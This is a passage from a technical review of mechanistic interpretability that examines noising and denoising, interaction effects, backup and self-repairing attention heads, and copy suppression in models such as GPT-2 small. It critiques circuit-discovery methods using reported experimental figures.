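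| | Head clean | Head corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Bypass clean** | $Y(r,h)$ | $Y(r,h')$ |
| **Bypass corrupted** | $Y(r',h)$ | $Y(r',h')$ |

Noising compares the two entries in the top row, and denoising compares the two in the bottom row:

$$\text{noising} = Y(r,h) - Y(r,h') \qquad\qquad \text{denoising} = Y(r',h) - Y(r',h')$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction:

$$\text{INT} = Y(r,h) - Y(r,h') - Y(r',h) + Y(r',h')$$

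Noising therefore measures the denoising effect plus the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect and the noising effect the natural indirect effect. "Pure" is a little misleading, since both effects of the head depend on the values in the rest of the network, which are corrupted in denoising and clean in noising.

An input of the OR pair has a noising effect of 0 and a denoising effect of 1, so its interaction is −1. An input of the AND pair has an interaction of +1. The dormant backup scores 0 on both tests, so its interaction is 0 and this measure cannot find it.

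The interaction can also be written in terms of curvature:

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \, \bar H \, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in the bypass. The matrix $\bar H$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs, and describes how nonlinear the later layers are in that region. The interaction is zero if the head or the bypass has the same value on both prompts, or if the effects of the two changes on the output add. It tends to be small when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar.

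Experimental results are consistent with this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models, once by noising and once by denoising. They then compared the two rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, with one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
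| IOI, with the names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, with unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, with unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, GPT-2 medium 355 million and GPT-2 XL 1.5 billion. The lowest correlations may exaggerate the disagreement because they weight every head equally. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, and if most of them hardly affect the task, their order is largely arbitrary in both rankings.

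Similar prompts keep the interaction small but can hide parts of the mechanism. When the names are swapped, both IOI prompts contain a repeated name, and ranking heads by noising puts all four induction heads outside the top 26. Induction head 5.5 ranks second when the names are unrelated instead.

### The IOI heads measured both ways

The next table gives the average change in logit difference for some of the IOI heads over 1,000 prompt pairs with unrelated names.

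| Head | Job | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |

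Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but only the twelfth-largest noising effect. Head 9.6 ranks second by denoising effect and 142nd by noising effect. Its noising effect is negative, meaning the model does slightly better on average without it, so a search that kept only helpful heads would discard it even though it is one of the three name movers.

Denoising misses different heads. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, so restoring a single head that detects or passes on the repetition has little effect when the rest of the chain is still processing the corrupted prompt. Noising places all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads among the top 26, but denoising places only 5.5 of them there.

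Adding the two effects, as Chen and colleagues propose, would give every head in the table a clearly positive score, the lowest being 0.452 for head 4.11. The sum is useful for finding components. The interaction gives a clue to how they are arranged, but heads with different functions can have interactions of the same sign. The two negative name movers, for instance, have positive interactions, like the S-inhibition heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the signs because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do. The effects also vary a lot across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than its average.

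### Removing components together

Interactions also arise between components that a researcher removes together. For two components A and B, the cross-interaction is the joint effect minus the separate ones:

$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = \text{effect}(A \text{ and } B) - \text{effect}(A) - \text{effect}(B)$$

The interaction is positive if each component matters more once the other is gone, as in the OR pair ($1-0-0=1$), and negative if each matters less, as in the AND pair ($1-1-1=-1$). The signs are reversed for the single-component interaction, which is measured with the rest of the network intact instead of missing.

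Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect of a larger set equals the sum of the single effects plus one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets. Even accurate scores for single heads therefore can't predict the effect of removing the whole set unless most of these interactions are negligible.

Ablation effects are not additive in the IOI circuit. Ablating its 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75 on average, but ablating all 144 heads, including those 26, lowers it by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the difference. They help the model when the circuit is intact, so ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them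 as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

Joint effects make circuit faithfulness harder to interpret, because faithfulness reflects the joint effect of the heads outside the circuit. They also complicate the common test of removing a circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears, since the remaining heads can cause part of the damage.

The second and third MLP layers of GPT-2 small are partly redundant on the greater-than task. Ablating the second lowers the score by 0.374, ablating the third lowers it by 0.517, and ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. Each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other, but each also has a sizeable effect of its own, so a search that ablates one component at a time would find both and underestimate their combined importance.

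### Why compiled test models are too easy

Researchers often test discovery methods on transformers whose circuits they know in advance. The compiler Tracr produces such models by translating a short human-written program into a transformer's weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 Tracr programs from a benchmark repository and found practically no interaction in 99 of them, for any component or pair of inputs. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

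The reason is that the compiler gives each variable its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it requires. Patching one component then affects only the operations that use its output, and the effects of patching different components usually add up. They can interact only if one of those operations also uses something else that differs between the prompts, as when it compares two counts.

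In a model without interactions, noising and denoising give the same score, and the effect of removing several components is the sum of their separate effects, so testing components one at a time is reliable. Conmy and colleagues included Tracr models in their tests of ACDC. Success on such models shows that a method can recover a circuit when there are no interactions, but it is weak evidence that the method works on a language model, where interactions reduce the strongest name mover's measured effect by nearly nine tenths.

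### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues looked for redundancy in the connections between components. They describe a circuit as a combination of AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs. They ran each search once with noising and once with denoising, keeping the same number of edges each time. They labelled edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER.

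They tested the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing one edge of an OR gate hardly changed the output. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one, and for ADDER gates it did much more.

The labels also match what researchers know about the IOI circuit. With ACDC, the inputs of an AND gate usually come from heads with different functions. An induction head, for example, needs input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. The inputs of an OR gate nearly always come from heads with the same function, as when several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head. ADDER gates often involve MLP layers and tend to connect distant components.

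Chen and colleagues list the three name movers' connections to the output as an ADDER gate, which seems to conflict with the large negative interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for them. But the two studies patch different things. Later heads can respond when the whole name mover is patched, as with the dormant backup, but not when only its edge to the output is patched.

The number of edges found for each gate type depends on the search method. ACDC finds nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. EAP and Edge Pruning find far fewer OR edges, and Edge Pruning also finds few AND edges, because both methods favour edges with large individual effects. With all three methods, ADDER gates contribute the most to the output, which supports Mueller's remark that causes in networks usually combine additively.

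Chen and colleagues' own analysis implies a flaw in the labelling. With noising, ACDC and Edge Pruning keep one input of each OR gate. Denoising also finds that input, so it is labelled ADDER. One input of each AND gate is mislabelled in the same way. For two-input gates, half of the AND and OR edges would be mislabelled, so the reported shares probably understate redundancy.

Combining noising and denoising made circuits more complete, but for ACDC and Edge Pruning it barely changed faithfulness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the advantage of a more complete circuit hard to show with the usual faithfulness score.

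### A small network that sorts numbers

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a much larger joint effect in a transformer with four layers and four heads per layer. Ye trained the model from scratch, with ten different random starting points, to sort lists of three to seven numbers, and tested it on longer lists. Some components seemed important based on their gradients, which measure how strongly the loss responds to small changes in their weights, but did little damage when ablated individually. Ablating one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points, which Ye describes as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results.

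That factor is too high because it compares the joint loss with the average loss from removing one component, not with the sum of the separate losses. Ye counts 35 such heads across the ten networks, or three to four in each. If Ye removed all of them, the separate losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss was about four times that.

The results also vary widely between networks. In two of them, removing components together cut accuracy from over 70% to zero, although removing them singly had lowered it by less than 3 points. In another, removing single components lowered accuracy by 9 points each and removing them together lowered it by only 14, so there was no sign of redundancy. Each network has only 20 components, so removing three or four is a drastic intervention. Ye leaves testing pretrained language models to later work.

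### Evidence since Mueller's concession

Of these findings, Chen and colleagues' OR gates come closest to the example of the two stones. In these gates, several active connections feed into the same component of GPT-2 small, a pretrained language model, and removing one makes little difference. But the model is not large by current standards, and the labels are imperfect.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that more than one subset could be sufficient for a behaviour. It also found that zero ablation and resample ablation gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so whether a neuron seems redundant can depend on what replaces its output.

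Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence in larger models, using ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, for instance by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The circuits differed depending on whether the prompts used common or rare tokens, and even between repeated searches on the same kind of prompt. However, edges found on one kind of prompt also helped on the others. They conclude that many edges are individually dispensable and that greedy pruning has to keep some of these and remove others.

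Many of the edges that varied between conditions may have been unnecessary for the task rather than alternative ways of doing it. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

### Why training spreads a function over several parts

Dropout can produce redundancy, but it is unlikely to be the general explanation. This training technique switches off random parts of the network at each step, so that the network can't rely on any single part. The study on recovering weight-space mechanisms built a deliberately redundant toy model by skipping each attention layer with a probability of 0.4 during training. However, *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that recent open language models such as LLaMA do not report using dropout.

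Redundancy may also arise because it speeds up training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied small networks that learned several induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. The heads' contributions added up, although one head was enough for the task. When the researchers disabled all but one of the eight second-layer heads throughout training, the network still reached nearly perfect performance, only slightly later. The study suggests that several heads may learn the same thing because each receives the same training signal, and that together they reduce the loss faster.

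Training may also exert little pressure to remove the surplus afterwards. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a one-layer model, simple enough to solve exactly, in which redundant heads persist and add noise to the output unless the attention function suppresses them. In a related model of learning from examples in the prompt, redundant heads eventually become harmless.

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, look for the cause in the training data. Text has hidden properties, such as its topic, that affect the next word, and different passages give separate clues to them. If the clues $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are independent given the hidden property $z$, an ideal predictor adds up the evidence:

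$$\log p(z \mid x_1, \dots, x_m) = \log p(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e_i(z, x_i) - \log p(x_1, \dots, x_m)$$

Here $e_i$ is the log-probability of clue $i$ given $z$. The argument assumes that learning to use one clue barely disturbs what the network has learned about the others. Under that assumption, different components specialise in different clues, and the network ends up with several estimates of the same property. These components resemble Mueller's geography and politics neurons, since they can substitute for each other when a text contains several clues but not when it contains only one.

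The final step assumes that the output responds less and less as estimates accumulate, which explains why each component adds little when the others are present. Diminishing returns do not imply the further conclusion of Rohweder and colleagues that removing one component does not lower the score of the right token on average. A logarithm, for example, flattens as its argument grows but still falls when the argument shrinks.

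Their experiments support the more modest claim. They trained small transformers on two kinds of artificial sequence with similar surface statistics, only one of which had a hidden property shared across the whole sequence. When they ablated single heads, later layers compensated in the models trained on sequences with the hidden property, but hardly at all in the others. The assumptions about learning and diminishing returns held in both cases, which suggests that the data caused the difference. Larger models showed the same contrast. One trained on an artificial grammar compensated for ablated layers, as did OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters trained on natural text, but one trained on sequences with only short-range patterns did not.

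The architecture may also contribute. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) compared three GPT-2 models with the same number of parameters but 6, 12 or 24 heads per layer. A measure of how well heads can substitute for one another rose from 0.20 to 0.26 in the models with more, smaller heads. This correlation does not prove a cause, because there were only three models and changing how they were split into heads also changed them in other ways.

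Even with the same data and architecture, the number of heads needed to change a model's answer can vary widely by chance. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in their random starting point. All ten solved the IOI task with 91% to 99% accuracy. The researchers transplanted the outputs of a set of heads from one prompt into another and counted how often the model switched to the first prompt's answer. To make it switch more than 90% of the time, they needed one head in two of the runs, two heads in four and three heads in three. In the last run, the smallest set they found had five heads.

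These numbers measure how widely a function is spread, but not whether it is overdetermined. To change the answer, the transplanted heads have to outweigh all the others, which still push toward the original one. If that takes three heads, each might have been enough alone without this opposition, or each might supply only part of the function.

The spread also changes during training. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end, while the smallest set of heads that He and colleagues found changed size twelve times, ranging from one head to five. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a Pythia run in which the mechanism for subject–verb agreement spread over more neurons after a setback in training and later became concentrated again. The paper does not determine what caused these shifts. Researchers therefore cannot infer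 how redundant a model's circuits are from its training recipe or its accuracy, and a measurement at one checkpoint may not hold at the next.

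## Backup components and self-repair

Backup components are one form of self-repair, in which later parts of a network make up for some of the damage an ablation causes. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studies a related but separate ability, recovery from misspelt or missing words in the prompt.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022, when they removed the three name mover heads and other heads replaced them. To find the replacements, they measured how much each remaining head then contributed directly to the logit difference. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, Wang's team labelled eight heads as backups because their contributions exceeded a 2% threshold, but only four of the eight behaved much like name movers.

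Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused self-repair. But in 2023, McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Dropout may contribute in other models, but it isn't necessary.

McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt and later layers are recomputed. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because replacing the output also removes information that later layers use.

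In the examples that McGrath and colleagues show, one later attention layer increased its contribution after an ablation, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads in place of severed ones. The name describes only part of the repair, because late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also compensated by lowering it less. For ablations at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from these MLP layers.

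Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, so ablating a layer there reveals only about 30% of its direct effect. At layer 23, the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response. This means the response was highly predictable, not that it restored 92% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues had started out working on an automated ablation method similar to ACDC. They concluded that such methods can still detect some of the effect because the repair is incomplete, but that ranking components by ablation effect does not fully reflect how the intact network computes.

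### Self-repair of single heads

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary training text, using a million tokens for most models. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

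where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the right token. If ablating it lowers that token's logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Most heads matter for only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged their measurements over the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, even for a single head. On some tokens there was almost no repair, and on others the model predicted the right token better without the head. No simple rule, such as "late heads are 70% repaired", fitted the data.

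### Repair without a backup

Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them. The only remaining candidate was LayerNorm, the normalisation step just before the logits. It divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. If $S'$ is its value after the ablation, the right token's logit changes by

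$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

The second term is the expected loss, slightly rescaled. The first term amplifies everything the other components have written. A head that strongly predicts the right token usually points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream and makes $S'$ smaller than $S$. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$ instead of −0.5. More than half of the expected loss has disappeared, even though no other component has taken over the head's role.

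For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Averaged over many layers, LayerNorm offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. In places they describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

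Another part of the repair comes from individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. The head's direct effect is $x$, but removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, the single-neuron version of what McGrath and colleagues saw in late MLP layers. On this view, the repair comes from losing suppression that was already present before the head was removed.

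A few neurons can do much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the strongest repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens, so an analyst could not list a fixed set of backup neurons for that head. Picking out the strongest neurons also exaggerates their share of the repair, because many others shift slightly in both directions, and these shifts partly cancel.

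### Why other heads can take over

Rushing and Nanda suggest that some heads take over because many components do the same kind of work in turn, each reducing the error left in the residual stream's current estimate of the answer. An early head that copies the right name may also signal that no more copying is needed. If an analyst removes that head, the signal that a name is needed remains, and a later head responds to it.

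The IOI heads provide some support for this explanation. The backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text when no head is missing. They start doing this on IOI prompts when they receive the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The word "backup" may therefore describe when a head acts relative to other heads on one kind of prompt, rather than a special function. The explanation doesn't cover every head, since Rushing and Nanda had the impression that previous-token and induction heads are not repaired.

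They also warn that some self-repair may be an artefact of ablation, which can put a network into states that no prompt would produce. The LayerNorm effect is one such artefact. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding LayerNorm's scale fixed, or using path patching.

Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about circuit discovery. They argue that a search only has to sort components into those that belong in the circuit and those that don't, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that the result seldom changes even when self-repair hides a large share of a component's effect. This is plausible for averages over ordinary text, but circuit searches use narrow sets of similar prompts, where they accept that repair can be complete or excessive. In the IOI task, for example, noising makes the second strongest name mover look slightly harmful.

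### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues search for backups by removing the primary components first. The analyst supplies a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers. For every other head $u$, conditional co-ablation compares the effect of ablating $u$ when $S$ is missing with its effect when $S$ is present:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

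Here $z_M$ is the list of logits after ablating the set $M$, and $z_\emptyset$ is the list for the intact model. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits as its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. Raising all logits equally counts as zero change because it does not alter the probabilities. The measure does not depend on the correct answer, so the method needs no labelled data.

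A backup should score well above zero because its effect grows once $S$ is removed. A component that matters equally with and without $S$ scores zero, and so does one that never matters. Scoring the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small takes 283 passes over the prompts, not counting the intact run. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, scoring took six minutes on one GPU.

Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's own behaviour in the intact model can always find a backup. Their construction has a backup $b$ and an irrelevant component $n$. Both have activation 1, and ablation sets it to 0. The logits are

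$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

where $a_b$ is the backup's activation, $w$ is the contribution that raises the right answer, and $q$ is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is missing. The activation of $n$ does not appear in the formula at all.

1. With the primary set present, $q = 1$ and the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Ablating $b$ changes nothing, and ablating $n$ changes nothing.
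2. The gradient of the logits with respect to $a_b$ is $(1-q)w$, which is also zero. The gradient with respect to $a_n$ is zero too.
3. The two components therefore have the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect, so any score computed from these three quantities ranks them equally.
4. With the primary set removed, $q = 0$ and the bracket equals $a_b$. The backup now supplies all of $w$. Ablating it removes $w$ from the logits, while ablating $n$ still has no effect.

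The proof covers a perfectly dormant backup and scores computed for one component at a time. It does not rule out detecting the backup in the intact model by comparing how components vary together across prompts, inspecting the weights, or scoring the connection from the primary to the backup. Scoring that connection revealed the backup in the dormant-backup toy circuit.

### Results on the IOI backups

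The three name movers contributed 2.52 directly to GPT-2 small's average logit difference, yet removing them lowered it only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39. The documented backups therefore supplied only about half of the repair from attention heads. Some of the rest came from heads that stopped reducing the logit difference.

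Removing the backups along with the name movers lowered the logit difference by 1.30, although the separate effects of the eleven heads add up to only 0.67. Even then, about half the original difference remained.

Gong and colleagues tested whether their score ranks the eight documented backups above the other candidate heads. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a random head from the rest. A random ranking has an expected AUC of 0.5.

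| What the ranking uses | Removes the name movers? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | No | 0.603 |
| AtP* (gradient estimate) | No | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after removal | Yes | 0.758 |
| Similarity of activity to the name movers' | No | 0.93 |
| Growth in the AtP* score after removal | Yes | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Yes | 0.941 |
| Attention to the right name | No | 0.96 |
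| Growth in direct contribution to the answer | Yes | 0.971 |

The main comparison is between 0.941 and 0.665, the best result for a standard attribution method on the intact model. It supports measuring the change between the two conditions, since AtP* does almost as well when used that way. But two other rankings reach 0.93 or more without removing anything, because they are built with knowledge of the name movers, such as which heads these are or where they attend, and because the real backups are not fully dormant.

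The labels also favour methods that remove the name movers, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups that way. To check this, Gong and colleagues built a second reference set of five dormant heads, using attention patterns, weights and contributions in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for single ablation and 0.955 for similarity of activity.

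Despite an AUC of 0.941, a short list of the highest-scoring heads contains many errors. Only four of the eight documented backups were among the top eight heads, and about six were among the top twenty. Some of the apparent errors may be real backups missing from the 2022 list.

Two controls make it unlikely that the method simply responds to damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, in the harm caused by removing them, and in how much the output changed. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an AUC of about 0.40. The second control held LayerNorm's scale fixed, which raised the AUC to 0.983, so the backups' growth is not a LayerNorm artefact.

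Another experiment tested whether the selected heads are responsible for the repair. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held eight heads at their intact outputs, so that those heads could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57 when the eight were documented backups, 0.90 when they were chosen by conditional co-ablation and 0.27 when they were random. But it fell by 1.36 when they were the top eight heads from AtP*, none of which is a documented backup. A large drop therefore doesn't show that the heads held fixed are known backups, and the AtP* result again suggests that other heads take part in the repair.

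### Completing a circuit

Gong and colleagues then added their eight top-ranked heads to an incomplete IOI circuit. They measured incompleteness as the gap between how much removing the name movers lowers the circuit's score and how much it lowers the full model's. The gap was 0.47 without the added heads, 0.24 with them, and 0.50 with eight random heads instead. It was 0.30 for the circuit that Wang and colleagues documented.

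This test is narrower than the 2022 completeness criterion because it removes only one subset of the circuit, the name movers. A low incompleteness score also does not necessarily mean that the circuit contains the right heads. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect before it, gave the lowest score, 0.18, but only one of its top eight heads was a documented backup.

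To test whether the chosen heads perform the same function as the documented backups, the researchers removed them together with the name movers and compared the resulting logit difference with the one they got by removing the documented backups instead. The two values differed by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads. This is a modest improvement, given that the intact model's logit difference on the task is 2.57.

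### The primary set and results beyond IOI

The main practical limit is that the analyst must supply the primary set. Part of the right set is enough, since supplying just one name mover gave an AUC of 0.94. Including wrong heads does more harm than omitting right ones. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Supplying the induction heads instead of the name movers gave 0.36.

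Single noising ablations are a poor way to choose the primary set, because self-repair hides the primary components too. Denoising is more promising where the primary components act directly on the output, as the name movers do. An analyst could also add the discovered backups to the primary set and rerun the method to look for backups of the backups, but the method has no rule for when to stop.

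Beyond the IOI backups, the evidence for conditional co-ablation is weak. Gong and colleagues removed four groups of heads, using three types of prompt for each. They measured how much repair each remaining head performed by fixing its output at the value it had in the intact model, then compared this with the head's conditional co-ablation score. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement. By group, it ranged from 0.03 for duplicate-token heads to 0.20 for name movers. These correlations cover all heads, so they may understate the method's usefulness if most heads perform almost no repair, because the ranking among those heads would be mostly noise. Still, the score does not reliably predict how much repair a given head performs.

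Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters, removing each model's four strongest induction heads together with ten heads chosen by their method. This did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models, but it did more damage than removing the next ten induction heads in only five. Removing heads chosen by AtP*, which uses only the intact model, did slightly more damage on average, at 6.9 times that of random removal compared with 6.7 times for their method. Induction heads may be a poor test case for backups if, as Rushing and Nanda suspect, models do not compensate for their removal.

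### Backups that do not respond

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the documented backups one by one. If a head is a backup for the name movers, noising it should do more damage once the name movers are removed. For three of the four heads that most resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), the effect of noising changed by no more than 0.02.

Some of the other documented backups did respond. The effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and those of heads 10.6 and 11.9 rose by 0.10 and 0.07. Head 11.2 lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 without the name movers.

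These results are compatible with Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups' combined contribution tripled. That figure is a total for eight heads, so a few of them could account for much of it. It also includes only what the heads write directly to the output, whereas the effect of ablating a head includes the response of later components, which may compensate again. The two studies also used different replacements for the heads' outputs. One used zeros, and the other used values from a contrasting prompt.

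The label "backup name mover" therefore covers heads that behave differently. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 look more like parallel contributors, which do a similar job to the name movers even when the name movers are present. Denoising finds such heads. Head 10.2 fits the usual idea of a backup much better, and finding it requires removing the name movers.

### A search that found no backup circuit

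In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for a backup to an entire circuit. The models' task was to complete sentences such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing or an event. The researchers used EAP-IG to find a circuit for this distinction in each of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. Each circuit was the smallest they found with at least 85% faithfulness, and contained about 2% to 13% of the model's connections.

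They then deleted the circuit and ran the search again on what was left. The best new circuit had a faithfulness below 0.05% in every model. When they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked connections, the best new circuit had a faithfulness between 1.6% and 5.6%.

This search could have found a compact second route from prompt to output that is entirely separate from the first. Its failure to find one is good evidence that these models have no such route for this task, or at least none that EAP-IG can detect. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy could still be spread over a much larger set of connections, or that a backup could appear only with other prompts or another measure.

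A more serious limitation is that the deleted connections included one that a backup would probably need. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer is among the highest-ranked in these circuits, and that layer seems to prepare information about the verb that later layers use to favour a person or a thing. Cutting this connection would therefore probably disable a backup among the later layers along with the primary. Deleting the top 20 connections from the otherwise intact models had already reduced faithfulness to between 1.4% and 5.6%, so almost no behaviour was left for a second search to explain.

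The same procedure would probably have missed the IOI backups. Wang and colleagues found them by removing three heads near the output while keeping the earlier heads that detect the repeated name. If they had also removed those earlier heads, the backups would have had no signal indicating which name to copy. A comparable test for animacy would remove only the late MLP layers that write the preference to the output, keep the first MLP layer connected, and look for components whose effects grow.

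## Cancelling pathways and components that oppose the answer

Some components of a trained network lower the score of the right answer. Whether they distort ablation results depends on what they respond to. Suppose a head adds 5 to a logit and an unrelated neuron subtracts 4. Ablating the head still lowers the logit by 5, because the neuron goes on subtracting 4. But if the neuron is responding to the head, as in anti-erasure, ablating the head removes both terms and the logit falls by only 1. In general, if later components take away a share $\rho$ of a head's direct contribution $d$, ablation measures

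$$(1-\rho)\,d$$

When $\rho = 1$, the cancellation is complete and the head seems to do nothing, like $X_1$ in the three-variable example. When $\rho$ is smaller, the head still has an effect, but a search may rank it too low or drop it because it falls below the threshold. Lowering the threshold can recover a partly opposed head but not a fully cancelled one.

### Copy suppression

The best-understood opposing components are the two negative name movers of the IOI circuit, heads 10.7 and 11.10. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explains what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that token's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The paper calls this copy suppression, and on average it improves the model's predictions. It hurts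 performance on the IOI task because the right answer is a name that has already appeared.

The head's weights support this description. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also removed everything the head does except copy suppression. The reduced head could attend only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and could only lower those tokens' logits. It kept 76.9% of the original head's effect on the output.

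Why training produces such heads is less clear. McDougall and colleagues suggest three explanations, one of which is that the heads curb overconfidence. Removing head 10.7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident.

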